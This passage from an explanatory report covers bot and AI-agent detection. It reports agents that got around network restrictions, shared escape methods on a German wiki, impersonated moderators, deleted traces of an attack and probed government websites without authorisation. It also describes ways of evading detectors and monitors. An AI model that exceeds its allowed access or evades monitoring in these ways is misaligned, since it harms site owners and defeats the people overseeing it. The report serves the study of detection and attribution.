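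Across six test datasets, average recall doubled from 42% to 84%, and precision rose from 52% to 64%. The gain was much smaller on a combined test set, where F1 rose from 73% to 77%. The six datasets were not independent, since one consisted of the people from a second and the bots from a third. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on which datasets a researcher chooses.

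Each specialised classifier also adds another chance of a false alarm. If six of them each wrongly flag 2% of people, and their errors are independent, about 11% of people (1 − 0.98⁶) will be wrongly flagged by at least one. The general classifier can outvote some of these errors, but developers who add a specialist for every new kind of agent need to keep measuring the false positive rate.

An ensemble makes retraining easier because developers can add a classifier for a new kind of bot without changing the others. In Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues' test, this took fewer labelled examples than retraining the old Botometer, but someone still has to find and label them. Hays and colleagues doubt that more datasets of the usual sort will help much, because simple rules could identify which dataset a bot came from, even among bots of the same type. A classifier trained to detect fake followers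 may therefore work well only on the ones that a single research team bought.

Labels also go out of date. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues inspected by hand 50 of the 332 accounts that were labelled human but that only the new system scored as likely bots. They found that most of the labels were no longer accurate. Some accounts had been inactive for years, while others now spread spam or were controlled by outside apps. An agent's account could change in the same way whenever its operator switches to a new model.

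Some methods rely less on labels. *BotSSCL* (2024) describes a detector that first learns patterns from unlabelled accounts, and reports that it generalised well in LOBO tests on two datasets. Anomaly detection needs no examples of misbehaviour, because it flags whatever departs from normal activity. It can find activity that no classifier has been trained on, but someone still has to work out what that activity is. On DseWiki, a simple count of edits would have revealed the surge, but the wiki's moderator noticed it without any software and took it for spam. Anomaly detection also needs a stable picture of normal activity, which is hard to maintain on sites where harmless agents are multiplying.

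Related methods look for groups of accounts that act alike. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues think these methods may lose less accuracy on new data. Yang and colleagues point out that coordinated accounts are not always automated, so the methods could also flag a group of human campaigners.

Testing a detector on data newer than its training data shows how quickly its accuracy declines, though it does not make the detector more accurate. TESSERACT, a framework that Pendlebury and colleagues published in 2019 for evaluating malware detectors, requires every training example to be older than every test example, so that a classifier cannot learn from data that would not yet exist in real use. The test data must contain malicious and harmless programs in realistic proportions. Both kinds must also come from the same period, so that the classifier cannot separate them by age. Hays and colleagues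 found a similar problem in a dataset from 2011, where an account's creation date was one of the best clues because the spam accounts were mostly new.

Developers could train a detector of misbehaving agents on sessions from January to June and report its recall separately for July, August and September. If recall was 94% in July, 92% in August and 61% in September after a model release, the average of 82% would hide the drop. But this method can only measure past changes, and the next release might change an agent's behaviour more or less than the last one did.

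### The shortage of labelled data

All these tests need data, and outside researchers have been losing access to it. To score an account, the full version of Botometer had to fetch the account's 200 most recent tweets and recent mentions of it from Twitter. When Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023, tools like this lost the data they needed to score current accounts and to collect examples of new kinds of bot for retraining. Yang and colleagues hoped that the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to share data with researchers, might help, but were unsure how much data researchers would get in practice.

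Small changes to a platform can also make a detector less accurate. In 2019 Twitter stopped reporting whether an account had location sharing switched on, which had been an important clue for detecting bots. Suspensions also remove bots from researchers' data, and the bots a platform is surest about may disappear first. By the time Echeverría and colleagues collected their data, Twitter had suspended all but one of the accounts in one class of spambots.

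For unfamiliar accounts, Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers label a batch of their own and train a new classifier. Labelling agents is difficult, and labelling their misbehaviour is harder still, because someone reading public posts often cannot find out what the operator authorised. The cases that outsiders have documented in 2026 also come overwhelmingly from one company's agents. DseWiki's published edits are less varied than their number suggests, because many came from similar agents doing similar tasks over a few weeks. A random split would put near-copies of the same messages in both the training and the test data.

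The natural alternative is to hold out whole episodes, as LOBO holds out whole botnets. Suppose researchers had five independent episodes of misbehaviour, and a detector recognised each one after training on the other four. With only five cases, the detector's true success rate on similar episodes could still be as low as 55% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If all five involved the same company's models, researchers could conclude very little about how well the detector would work on anyone else's.

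### What an accuracy figure should state

A figure such as "98% accurate" is useful for judging next year's agents only if the developers also report:

- which agents they tested, with the version of the model and of the software around it, and when they collected the data;
- what the test held out, whether random sessions or whole agents, versions, tasks, websites and devices;
- how they know the true label of each case, and whether the innocent cases came from the same places and period as the guilty ones;
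- recall and the false positive rate at a threshold they fixed before the test, along with the base rate in the test data;
- the result for each agent and each period, including the worst;
- how a very simple rule performs on the same data.

The perfect score that Kang and colleagues report for MARK applies only to the agents they tested, with the default browser settings. They kept the model behind each agent fixed, so the experiment could not show how accurate MARK would be after a company replaced that model. They acknowledge that they did not hold out later data or other versions for testing, and that accuracy may fall as agents change.

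## How bots and agents avoid detection

A detector can lose accuracy when a company releases a new model or when someone tries to defeat the detector. Evasion is any behaviour that lowers the chance of detection, whether or not it is deliberate. An operator may disguise accounts, or an agent may hide its activity without being told to. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents tried to delete traces of their work, can be read as an example of the second kind. An agent can also evade detection unintentionally, because an agent that does an ordinary task competently often looks like a person doing the same task. An agent that passed as a person for months was therefore not necessarily hiding.

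### The arms race on Twitter

Researchers have studied deliberate disguise the longest. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) examined three groups of Twitter accounts that imitated ordinary users much more closely than earlier spambots had. One group promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome, another a phone app, and the third products on Amazon.

Cresci and colleagues asked 247 Twitter users to pick out the spambots from a mix of accounts. At least three users judged each account, and the majority decided its label. They recognised 91% of the older kind of spambot but only 24% of the newer kind (328 of 1,393), and they mistook 8% of genuine accounts for spambots. An older spambot was therefore about 11 times as likely as a genuine account to be labelled a spambot, and a newer one only about 3 times as likely.

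Twitter also missed most of the newer spambots. When Cresci and colleagues checked, between 95% and 99.6% of the accounts in each newer group were still live, about the same share as for genuine accounts, but Twitter had suspended almost three quarters of a batch of fake followers the researchers had bought. Survival is only a rough measure of how well an account is disguised, though, since 89% of one group of older spambots were also still live.

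The researchers then tested several detectors on two of the newer groups, each mixed with an equal number of genuine accounts. The table compares the detectors' recall with the human judges'.

| Who or what judged the accounts | Candidate's supporters | Amazon advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8% | 51% |
| BotOrNot?, an early version of Botometer | 21% | 95% |
| A classifier designed for evolving spambots | 17% | 41% |
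| Clustering, mainly by the text of tweets | 36% | 31% |
| Clustering by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94% | 94% |
| Matching of accounts' sequences of actions | 97% | 86% |

The methods in the bottom two rows look for accounts that behave alike. Nearly a thousand accounts that retweet a politician within minutes of each new tweet are conspicuous, even if each would be unremarkable alone. The test probably overstates how well these methods work, because Cresci and colleagues had labelled the spambots by comparing accounts with one another, which is the same kind of evidence the methods use. They had also developed the action-matching method themselves, and they had to replace a step of the other method before it could separate the two kinds of account.

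### What language models changed

Language models have made it much easier for bots to disguise their writing. *What Does the Bot Say?* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) used language models to rewrite the posts of known Twitter bots, then ran existing detectors on the results. One detector's accuracy fell from 75.5% to about 65%, and another's from 73.7% to about 70%. The accuracy of the best detector built on language models fell less, from 89.9% to 85% at worst. In a GPT-4 evaluation, the rewritten posts mostly kept their original content, so the bots could still spread the same message.

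The paper's headline drop of up to 29.6% seems to come from a language model changing which accounts the bots followed, rather than from rewriting. It matches the fall in one detector's F1 from 0.766 to 0.539 after that change. The effect of rewriting is also uncertain, because the paper gives the first detector's original accuracy as 75.5% in one place and 84.5% in another. If the higher figure is right, rewriting lowered that detector's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, twice as much as the lower figure implies.

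Detectors have benefited from language models too. The review *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) reports gains of up to nine percentage points in F1 on a standard benchmark, but warns that overlap between training and test data can inflate such scores. Orenstein (2026) attacked these detectors in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* and reduced their accuracy by up to 48%, although a defence that combined several models kept accuracy at 86% under attack.

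Bots may evade detection without anyone intending it. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, gave several language models extra training on ordinary tweets to make them write like Twitter users. The researchers had propaganda campaigns in mind, but they did not tune the models against any detector. A classifier that was up to 99% accurate on posts from the original models did much worse on posts from the tuned ones, even after training on examples of them. People who judged tweets from a tuned version of GPT-4o were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The original GPT-4o had used far more emojis than people do (a difference of 0.92 out of a maximum of 1), and after tuning the difference almost disappeared (0.05). A company that tuned a support agent on its employees' emails might accidentally make the agent hard to recognise in the same way.

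People do no better with news articles. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements and could not reliably tell human writing from text by any of six language models.

A system can also learn ways to avoid detection that nobody designed. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* analyses a five-day experiment in which 80 bots spread opinions on a purpose-built social network. In training, the programs controlling the bots earned rewards for influencing users and received penalties when an automatic detector suspended their accounts. The developers chose the penalty, but the programs learned how to avoid it on their own. The bots were not language-model agents.

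The 86 active participants could report suspected bots each day. They never reported 38 of the 80 bots, and they did not improve over the five days, but they were also never told whether their reports were correct. When the researchers pooled the reports and gave more weight to the better reporters, recall was 51% and precision was 67%. Existing detectors had a precision of 35% to 56% on a set of accounts, about half of which were bots, so most did little better than guessing.

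Retraining on labelled accounts from the experiment raised one detector's F1 from 0.56 to 0.72. But the bots had no chance to respond to the retrained detector, which they would have in real use. The experiment also lacked a comparison group of bots trained without the penalty, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from learned disguise and how much from the detectors' unfamiliarity with a new platform. An AI agent could similarly learn to disguise its behaviour if its developers penalised it in training whenever a monitor flagged it.

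### Discoveries that depended on mistakes

Disguised accounts are often discovered because their operators make mistakes. In 2023, ChatGPT's refusals tended to contain the words "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. The phrase alone was a poor detector, since 76 of a sample of 100 accounts seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, and the researchers searched for those links and found a botnet of 1,140 accounts, which they named fox8.

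The botnet's operator had apparently been posting ChatGPT's replies without checking them. Yang and Menczer counted 1,205 tweets that revealed they were AI-written, about one per account, although some accounts had several. Without these slips, the accounts would have been very hard to identify individually. Botometer detected almost none of them. OpenAI's classifier for AI-written text did better, reaching an F1 of 0.84 in a test with equal numbers of bots and people. But at the same threshold it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts. When the researchers inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. Many of the rest had posted only one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" could get a high score.

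Yang and Menczer call fox8 probably "the tip of the iceberg", because other operators may be more careful. A small difference in care can have a large effect on who gets caught. Suppose each post has a 1% chance of being an accidental refusal, and each account makes 150 posts, which is about the fox8 average. The chance that an account gives itself away at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

If a more careful operator lets through only one refusal in a hundred, the chance that a search finds a given account is 1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰, or about 1.5%. If each operator ran 1,000 accounts, the search would find about 780 of the careless operator's and 15 of the careful one's. Anyone who studied only those accounts would think that nearly all such operators were careless.

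The search also favoured operators who asked for things that ChatGPT wouldn't write, since about 81% of the self-revealing tweets were refusals to write harmful content. An operator with milder requests, or with a model that seldom refuses, could have run an equally large botnet without appearing in the results. The OpenAI agents found in 2026 are a skewed sample too, because they turned to public websites largely as a result of their restrictions.

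Other cases become known only because the people responsible disclose them. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether AI-written arguments could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that they replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. They had set up 34 accounts, but within two weeks Reddit was hiding the posts of 21 of them, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). The experiment still produced 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers told the forum's moderators in March, and its users learned of the experiment in late April, five or six months after the first comments.

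Reddit's automated spam filters caught 62% of the accounts. Nobody outside Reddit knows whether the filters were reacting to AI-written text or to something simpler, such as how new the accounts were. The remaining 13 accounts continued for months. The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns" about AI authorship, but this is weak evidence that nobody was suspicious, because the forum's rules seem to have normally discouraged such accusations. In their announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the moderators assured users that discussing the fake accounts there would not break the rules.

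According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Zurich team objected to the word "bots" and a researcher reviewed and posted every comment, so these accounts were not autonomous agents. This made little difference to forum readers, who saw only the comments. An operator without a disclosure plan would have had little reason to tell them how the comments were produced.

### Cheap and costly signals

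A signal stays useful longer if an operator or agent would have to give something up to change it. Writing style is cheap to change. The extra training that Dawkins and colleagues gave their models cost between 3 cents and $26 and took at most about three hours. An agent can also change its signature on a wiki without giving anything up. Feng and colleagues treat an account's text and the accounts it follows as easy to change, but its creation date and follower count as hard to change.

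The goal is usually the hardest thing for an operator to change. The operator of fox8 could have removed every refusal message, but if the purpose was to promote three websites, the accounts would still have had to link to them. Cresci and colleagues make a similar argument about coordination: however sophisticated each spambot is, a large enough group leaves traces because its members share a goal. An operator can make those traces fainter by having each account promote a candidate a tenth as often, but would then need ten times as many accounts to give the candidate the same publicity.

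An operator who wanted a thousand differently worded posts once had to pay people to write them, but a language model can now do it for very little money. Checking for identical wording is therefore a less dependable way to detect coordination than it was. A shared target, such as a website or a candidate, is still hard for coordinated accounts to avoid.

Some operations have no shared target. The Zurich accounts argued against whatever view a user had posted, and together they wrote only 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that received about 7,000 a day. A method that looks for accounts promoting the same thing would have had little to find. A single misbehaving agent has no group to compare it with, although its goal may still be visible. For example, an agent that leaves an answer for other agents can change its name and style, but it has to put the answer somewhere they can read it.

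Signals that are hard to remove also may not show whether accounts are automated. If a thousand accounts promote the same three websites, that is good evidence that they work together, but people could still be running them by hand. Investigators connected fox8 to a language model through its refusal messages, which were among the easiest signals to remove.

### Whether to publish a signal

An investigator who finds a useful signal has to decide whether to reveal it. Yang and Menczer published the phrase, the three websites and a dataset of the accounts, and predicted that future bots would stop posting refusals.

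The main argument for publishing the phrase and the links is that others can check the finding. Without them, readers would have had to trust the researchers that 1,140 accounts belonged to one botnet. Other researchers can also build on the data. The detector TRACE-Bot, for example, was tested on the fox8 accounts. Publication also brings in more people to search, as happened after the DseWiki report. Secrecy may not protect much, since Yang and Menczer were not the only people who had the idea. They credit two Twitter users with inspiring the search.

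A simple detection signal may stop working soon after operators read about it, including for platforms that had been using it quietly. Published lists of telltale phrases can also end up in the training data of later models, which might learn to avoid those phrases even if no operator tells them to. Research on evasion carries a more direct risk because it can show operators what works. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they will control access to their data and trained models, but in the same paper they also promise to make their code and data public.

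It is hard to say how quickly operators react to publication. Yang and Menczer warned that the end of free access to Twitter's data might make their search impossible to repeat, which would also make their prediction hard to test.

The dispute over publishing the Zurich results was mainly about ethics. The moderators argued that publication would encourage more experiments on people who had not consented. The university at first replied that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). By the end of April, the researchers had decided not to publish, Ho reports. The moderators named the 13 accounts and at first left their comments up, so outsiders could read them. The full study behind the claim that nobody raised concerns has not appeared.

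The case for publishing a signal is strongest when the signal is hard to change, because operators gain little from knowing about it. The case is also fairly strong when the signal is used to search old records, since an agent that learns of it today can't easily rewrite what it posted last year. If a signal is easy to change, an investigator can collect and archive everything it turns up before publishing. But during the delay, the owners of affected sites remain unaware and the activity may continue. Keeping the signal secret for long is hard to justify if the finding accuses a named company, because the company can't properly answer evidence it hasn't seen.

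## How outside investigators traced agent activity in 2026

What Von Arx and colleagues published about their findings on DseWiki gave other people names, phrases and dates to search for elsewhere. Several later discoveries came from this kind of search. An investigator starts with a documented episode, searches other public records for its distinctive details, and dates whatever turns up. The investigator then compares the targets and timing of the new activity with those of the original episode, judges how likely it is that the same agents were responsible, and asks the suspected operator to confirm it.

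### Finding the wiki

The Hugging Face attack prompted the search that led to DseWiki, though the search did not start from any text in the attack. Von Arx and colleagues wondered whether other agents had also been writing to the internet, and tried several ways of finding them. In an appendix that Willison quotes, they describe asking Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of web software an agent with restricted access might still be able to write to. Its answer included forums and early wikis. When they asked for examples, the second wiki program it named was the one DseWiki appears to run on.

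The investigators guessed where a restricted agent would go and looked there. This method works even without a known phrase to search for, but it only finds activity in places that the investigators or their AI model think to check. For example, they would have missed an agent that left its notes in a shared spreadsheet unless someone had thought to check spreadsheets.

### From the first edit to the last

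The main events below come from the timeline in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, with a few details from Willison.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents try to edit a public test wiki |
| 24 May | Agents make their first successful edit to DseWiki and begin posting lists of useful links |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the new pages and starts removing them |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, and agents begin to address messages to one another |
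| 20 June | An agent posts a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another agent reports that it works |
| 21 June | Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI open the wiki for the first time |
| 22 June | The edits stop abruptly, after activity on 26 of the previous 30 days |
| 26 June | Visitors from 33 addresses linked to OpenAI open the wiki |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last few edits, on a different topic |

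The agents were working through sets of questions, usually five at a time. In one example they had almost 16 minutes for the first question and as little as 65 seconds for a later one, so an answer another agent had already posted was very useful. Willison counts about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, nearly all of the DseWiki activity.

Reuters reported more than 15,000 of these edits on DseWiki, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported roughly 17,000 and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported 18,000. The 18,000 figure is the researchers' estimate for all the wikis together. Cornelißen's lower count of 14,666, including 13,403 on DseWiki, covers only the edits in the released data.

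The researchers did not withdraw almost a fifth of their evidence. The gap of about 3,300 may come partly from deleted pages that nobody can recover and partly from edits that contained several messages, but this is a guess. For DseWiki, 13,403 is the safest number to use, because anyone can download the records and count them.

Ars Technica also reports that the posts carried 3,700 distinct names. The number of agents could be higher or lower, since agents could have shared names or used more than one.

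### Why the researchers named OpenAI

The names that suggested a link to OpenAI are better evidence of which model was used than of who ran the agents. OpenAI sells access to its models, and a customer's agent running on one of them might well call itself an OpenAI agent.

The agents' messages also described the restricted network they were working in, and Willison inferred from one of them that their web traffic passed through a system belonging to OpenAI. A customer's agents would not normally run there, so this points to OpenAI as the operator. But the evidence comes from the agents' own messages, and an outsider could not inspect the network to check it.

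The visits are a different kind of evidence because the wiki's software recorded them independently of anything the agents claimed. When people at OpenAI apparently opened the wiki on 21 June, no outsider had reported the activity and the site had long been dormant, so it is hard to think of a reason for the visit unrelated to the agents. The visits from the 33 addresses came five days later, and that day accounts for 30% of all the activity that Von Arx and colleagues attribute to individuals at the company. An address can show whose network a visitor used, but not why they visited. OpenAI's staff might also have wanted to look at a rival's agents if they had heard about them.

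The edits stopped the day after the first visit, which that alternative does not easily explain. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened. Suppose OpenAI had a 30% chance of stopping its own agents within a day of discovering them there, and another operator's run had a 1 in 60 chance of ending that day by coincidence. The stop would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.3 × 60 = 18 in favour of OpenAI, even after accounting for the visits.

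The run could also have ended on schedule, without OpenAI intervening, even if OpenAI was the operator. The company let some unusual activity continue that summer. On 27 June, its security staff traced an alert about unusual network activity to some evaluations and decided that the run could continue.

Investigators could not answer other questions, such as whether the lookup tasks were part of training or testing, without the agents' reasoning or the company's training records. Willison asks how thousands of agents chose this particular wiki, and suggests that training may have rewarded earlier agents for using it, so that later ones started out knowing about it. The edits are consistent with that explanation, but also with each new group of agents finding the site through a search.

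### Adding up clues that share a cause

Investigators who find another site with similar posts have to decide how much the clues add up to. Suppose that someone finds a page where agents have traded notes and, before weighing the clues, puts the odds that a certain company ran them at 1 to 10. The signatures contain the company's name, with a likelihood ratio of 20. The agents greet one another as that company's agents, with a ratio of 5, and the name also appears in the page titles, with a ratio of 4. If the clues are independent, the odds become

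(1/10) × 20 × 5 × 4 = 40,

or 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

But agents that share a page read what is on it. If one agent signed with the company's name and the others simply picked it up from there, the greetings and titles would have appeared no matter who ran the agents. Given the signatures, each then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds are

(1/10) × 20 × 1 × 1 = 2,

or 2 to 1, about 67%. The investigator has the same three observations in both calculations. What differs is how they came about, which the page itself may not reveal.

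The clues often overlap in part. If the greetings still had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 after the investigator accounted for the signatures, and the titles had a ratio of 2 after the investigator accounted for both, the odds would be 6 to 1. A fourth clue from the agents' own text would probably add even less. A visitor log or a statement from the site's owner would add more, because the agents did not write it.

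### Forged and borrowed labels

The name an agent signs with can be wrong. An operator can tell its agents to sign with a competitor's name, and a model that has learned from another company's chatbot may give that company's name by mistake. On DseWiki, agents posed as the moderators, so investigators knew that some names there were false.

The value of a label as evidence of who runs an agent depends on how often other people's agents carry it. Suppose half of a company's agents sign with its name, and 1 in 40 other agents does the same. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.025 = 20. If the story then gets into the news, and copycats and agents that have read about it raise the share among other agents to 1 in 4, the ratio falls to 2. Prior odds of 1 to 10 would then rise only to 1 to 5.

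Labels from before 4 September are much better evidence than later ones, provided the date is reliable. Wiki dates usually are, because the server timestamps each edit and visitors can't easily backdate it. Dates that authors type into their own posts are easier to fake.

To fake DseWiki, a hoaxer would have had to post thousands of notes on obscure statistics for weeks, on a site with almost no readers, months before anyone was looking. The effort required makes a hoax very unlikely for the wiki as a whole, but not for a single September post on another site that used the same vocabulary.

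Short technical tags are the easiest labels to fake, because anyone can add a few letters to a web address. More than 10,000 of the requests that agents sent to a US Department of Education website included a tag beginning with "oai", which looks like an abbreviation of OpenAI. The sender had no obvious reason to expect anyone to notice the tag, but it could still be fake.

### OpenAI's reply on the wiki

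Reuters had human sources as well as the edits. It reported on 4 September, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. OpenAI first told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in a report about it. The next day, according to SiliconANGLE, the company acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not made the episode public.

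Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI called the wiki incident "an instance of misalignment", meaning that its models had acted against its intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. The statement confirmed that OpenAI was the operator and supported the claim that the agents were misbehaving, but did not establish whether OpenAI's staff had stopped them on 22 June. Axios reported on 10 September that the German wiki was still the only site OpenAI had acknowledged.

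The confirmation also helped investigators with cases OpenAI had not discussed, because they could now compare other agents with a group whose operator was known.

### From the wiki to a link scanner

Cable and colleagues made that comparison in their study of the link scanner urlquery.net. They worked with Transluce, a non-profit AI research group, and published on 23 September. They collected about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that potentially came from agents. These agents had used the service to get around limits on their internet access.

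Cable and colleagues' confidence in their evidence varies by date. They are fairly confident about activity from 6 March 2026, when something tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics, using a more elaborate method each time a simpler one failed. The most elaborate method appears again in thousands of requests from mid-April onwards. Many of those requests were for data from the same sources that the agents on DseWiki used, and the number of requests dropped sharply on the same day as the number of wiki edits.

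That shared end date is strong evidence that the two streams of requests are linked. If two unrelated streams each ended at some point in a four-month period, the chance of their ending on the same day would be about 1 in 120. A single operator who stopped one run would end both at once. The shared date doesn't identify the operator or show whether the run was cut short or finished.

The evidence from November 2025 is weaker. It consists of bursts of attempts to look up old theme-park figures and Thai government data through different web addresses. Agents later sought the same sources, but these early attempts were simpler, and Cable and colleagues are less sure that the same agents made them. A person with a short script could have produced similar bursts.

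The three attempted break-ins that Cable and colleagues found all came during ordinary lookup tasks and involved only a few probes each. The targets were the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, a source of American statistics. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki group through shared targets, tactics and timing. Some DseWiki pages had "DataUSA" in their titles. They don't link the New Mexico attempt to the group, although it came within three days of the one on Data USA.

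An attribution made this way depends on both the link to the known group and the attribution of that group to a company. If an investigator is 90% sure that the wiki group probed Data USA and 95% sure that OpenAI ran that group, the probability that both are true is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. Once OpenAI confirms that it ran the group, the probability rises only to 90%, because the company has not confirmed the link to Data USA.

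A shared target is also weaker evidence of a common source if other companies' agents had reason to visit it. The Department of Education requests appear to match a question from a public Google benchmark, a set of test questions that any developer can run. Two unrelated agents could visit the same obscure page within days of each other while answering the same question.

### Where attribution stopped

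On 28 May and 9 June, the web archive Arquivo.pt captured 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency. The sender wanted data on Canadian divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests contained attacks instead of ordinary queries, and these apparently failed.

In their 30 September follow-up, Cable and colleagues say they do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI. However, they note similarities with activity they had attributed to the company: the use of Arquivo.pt, the persistent collection of obscure data, the search for security flaws and the time of year.

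These similarities are weaker evidence than they look. The wiki group was active on 26 of the 30 days from 24 May to 22 June. If another company's agents had visited the Canadian archive on two random days in that period, there would still be about a 75% chance that the wiki group was active on both. The matching dates can therefore multiply the odds that the wiki group visited the archive by at most about 1.3. Any capable agent that keeps failing to find an obscure figure might be expected to persist and search for flaws. The use of a Portuguese archive for a Canadian question is more distinctive, but agents from different developers might discover the same useful service. Cable and colleagues also do not list a target that the wiki group was known to share.

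The investigators were right not to name a company, even though OpenAI may well be the most likely candidate. If OpenAI had a 50% chance of being responsible and no other company had more than a 10% chance, naming OpenAI would be the best guess but would still be wrong half the time.

The table shows how far investigators got with five cases from public records.

| Case | Date of the activity or report | Attribution |
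|---|---|---|
| Data USA | 28 May | OpenAI, through a link to the wiki group |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | OpenAI, through a link to the wiki group |
| University of New Mexico | 25–26 May | No direct link to the wiki group |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Not confidently attributed to OpenAI |
| Searches of five newspaper archives | Report of 14 October | Model and operator unknown |

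Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page, which also carries reports by volunteers, describes searches of historical newspapers made through urlquery.net, the service at the centre of the September study. The volunteers did not attribute the searches to OpenAI's agents, and wrote "Model and operator unknown" in their summary. They used the same words in a report of 4 October about two attempts to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark, about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. One of the attempts split its code across 42 web addresses.

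Another volunteer report, also dated 14 October, does name the models. It describes versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok, none of them OpenAI's, trying to get past websites' bot checks during benchmark runs. The volunteers did not establish that any had succeeded. Knowing which model was used does not show who was running it, since anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it.

This report also affects the attribution of other cases. If attempts to get past a website's restrictions are common among OpenAI's agents and rare among everyone else's, finding one is good evidence that OpenAI was involved. Each report of another developer's model doing the same thing weakens that evidence. Investigators who had looked only at the cases from September could easily have concluded that the behavior was specific to one company's agents, when other companies' agents did it too.

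### Volunteers and second-hand errors

Most of the people who searched after 4 September worked without institutional backing. Six groups of independent investigators identified more than ten further websites that agents had used, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026). Nolan describes a high-school chemistry wiki with nearly 30 agent edits between May and July, and simple text-sharing sites where agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Slade Byrd, one of the DseWiki researchers, told Nolan that the new finds suggested agents were active both before and after the period covered by the original report.

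These investigators' findings were not wholly independent statistically. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller of Swarmchasers started with the data from DseWiki, and others may have done the same. Each new site is a new record, but if the original researchers had been wrong about the operator, anyone who found more of the agents by matching names and phrases would have repeated the error.

News reports also differed on how much the volunteers had established. On 10 September, Reuters attributed the additional sites to OpenAI's agents, while Axios wrote that most of the new sites had not been traced to any company. The two may have been describing partly different sites. Reuters had reviewed data itself, whereas Axios was describing the longer list from Swarmchasers, where most finds were a handful of posts and much had not been independently confirmed. *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites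 for unauthorised comms* (Geo News, 2026) reported OpenAI as saying that its review had so far not found activity matching the Hugging Face attack. That statement did not rule out that the agents on these sites were OpenAI's.

Neither Axios nor Nolan mentions a volunteer group retracting a finding. This is weak evidence that the groups are accurate, because both wrote within a week of the first report. A group also has little to retract if it says only that agents "likely" posted on a site and names no operator. If Swarmchasers named the wrong company, an outsider would struggle to prove it unless the real operator came forward.

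The clearest errors are in second-hand accounts. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public AI incident monitor with summaries it labels as AI-generated. Its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the DseWiki edits in spring 2024. A separate entry on the same events, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates their start to May 2023. Someone who relied on the monitor could count one episode as two and conclude that OpenAI's agents had been editing the wiki for three years.

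Human journalists also made mistakes. Nolan dated the July attack on Hugging Face to August. Ars Technica wrote that the DseWiki agents were probably being tested on their hacking abilities, but the researchers had evidence that the agents were looking up statistics. These mistakes matter more in attribution than in most reporting because investigators use dates and tasks to decide whether two groups of agents are the same.

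Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, and OpenAI's agents began communicating through the company's internal package server on 12 May. Von Arx and colleagues think these were two groups, so the dates, though correct, could mislead investigators into seeing one group using two message boards. Nolan explains that the agents on the wiki had permission to read the web, whereas those that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an environment meant to keep them off it.

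### What OpenAI and Australia confirmed

The Australian breaches received the fullest official confirmation of any of these cases. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced them on 23 September and said officials had heard nothing for almost three months. According to Smalley and Greig, he also said there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network. On 28 September OpenAI said its models had accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways in June, during internal training and evaluation.

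Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes his opening statement, in which he said the models had acted in ways they "were not directed to". This admission is weaker than the one in September, because an agent can do many things nobody directed it to do without breaking a rule. By the time he apologised, OpenAI had notified Australia of a sixth government website.

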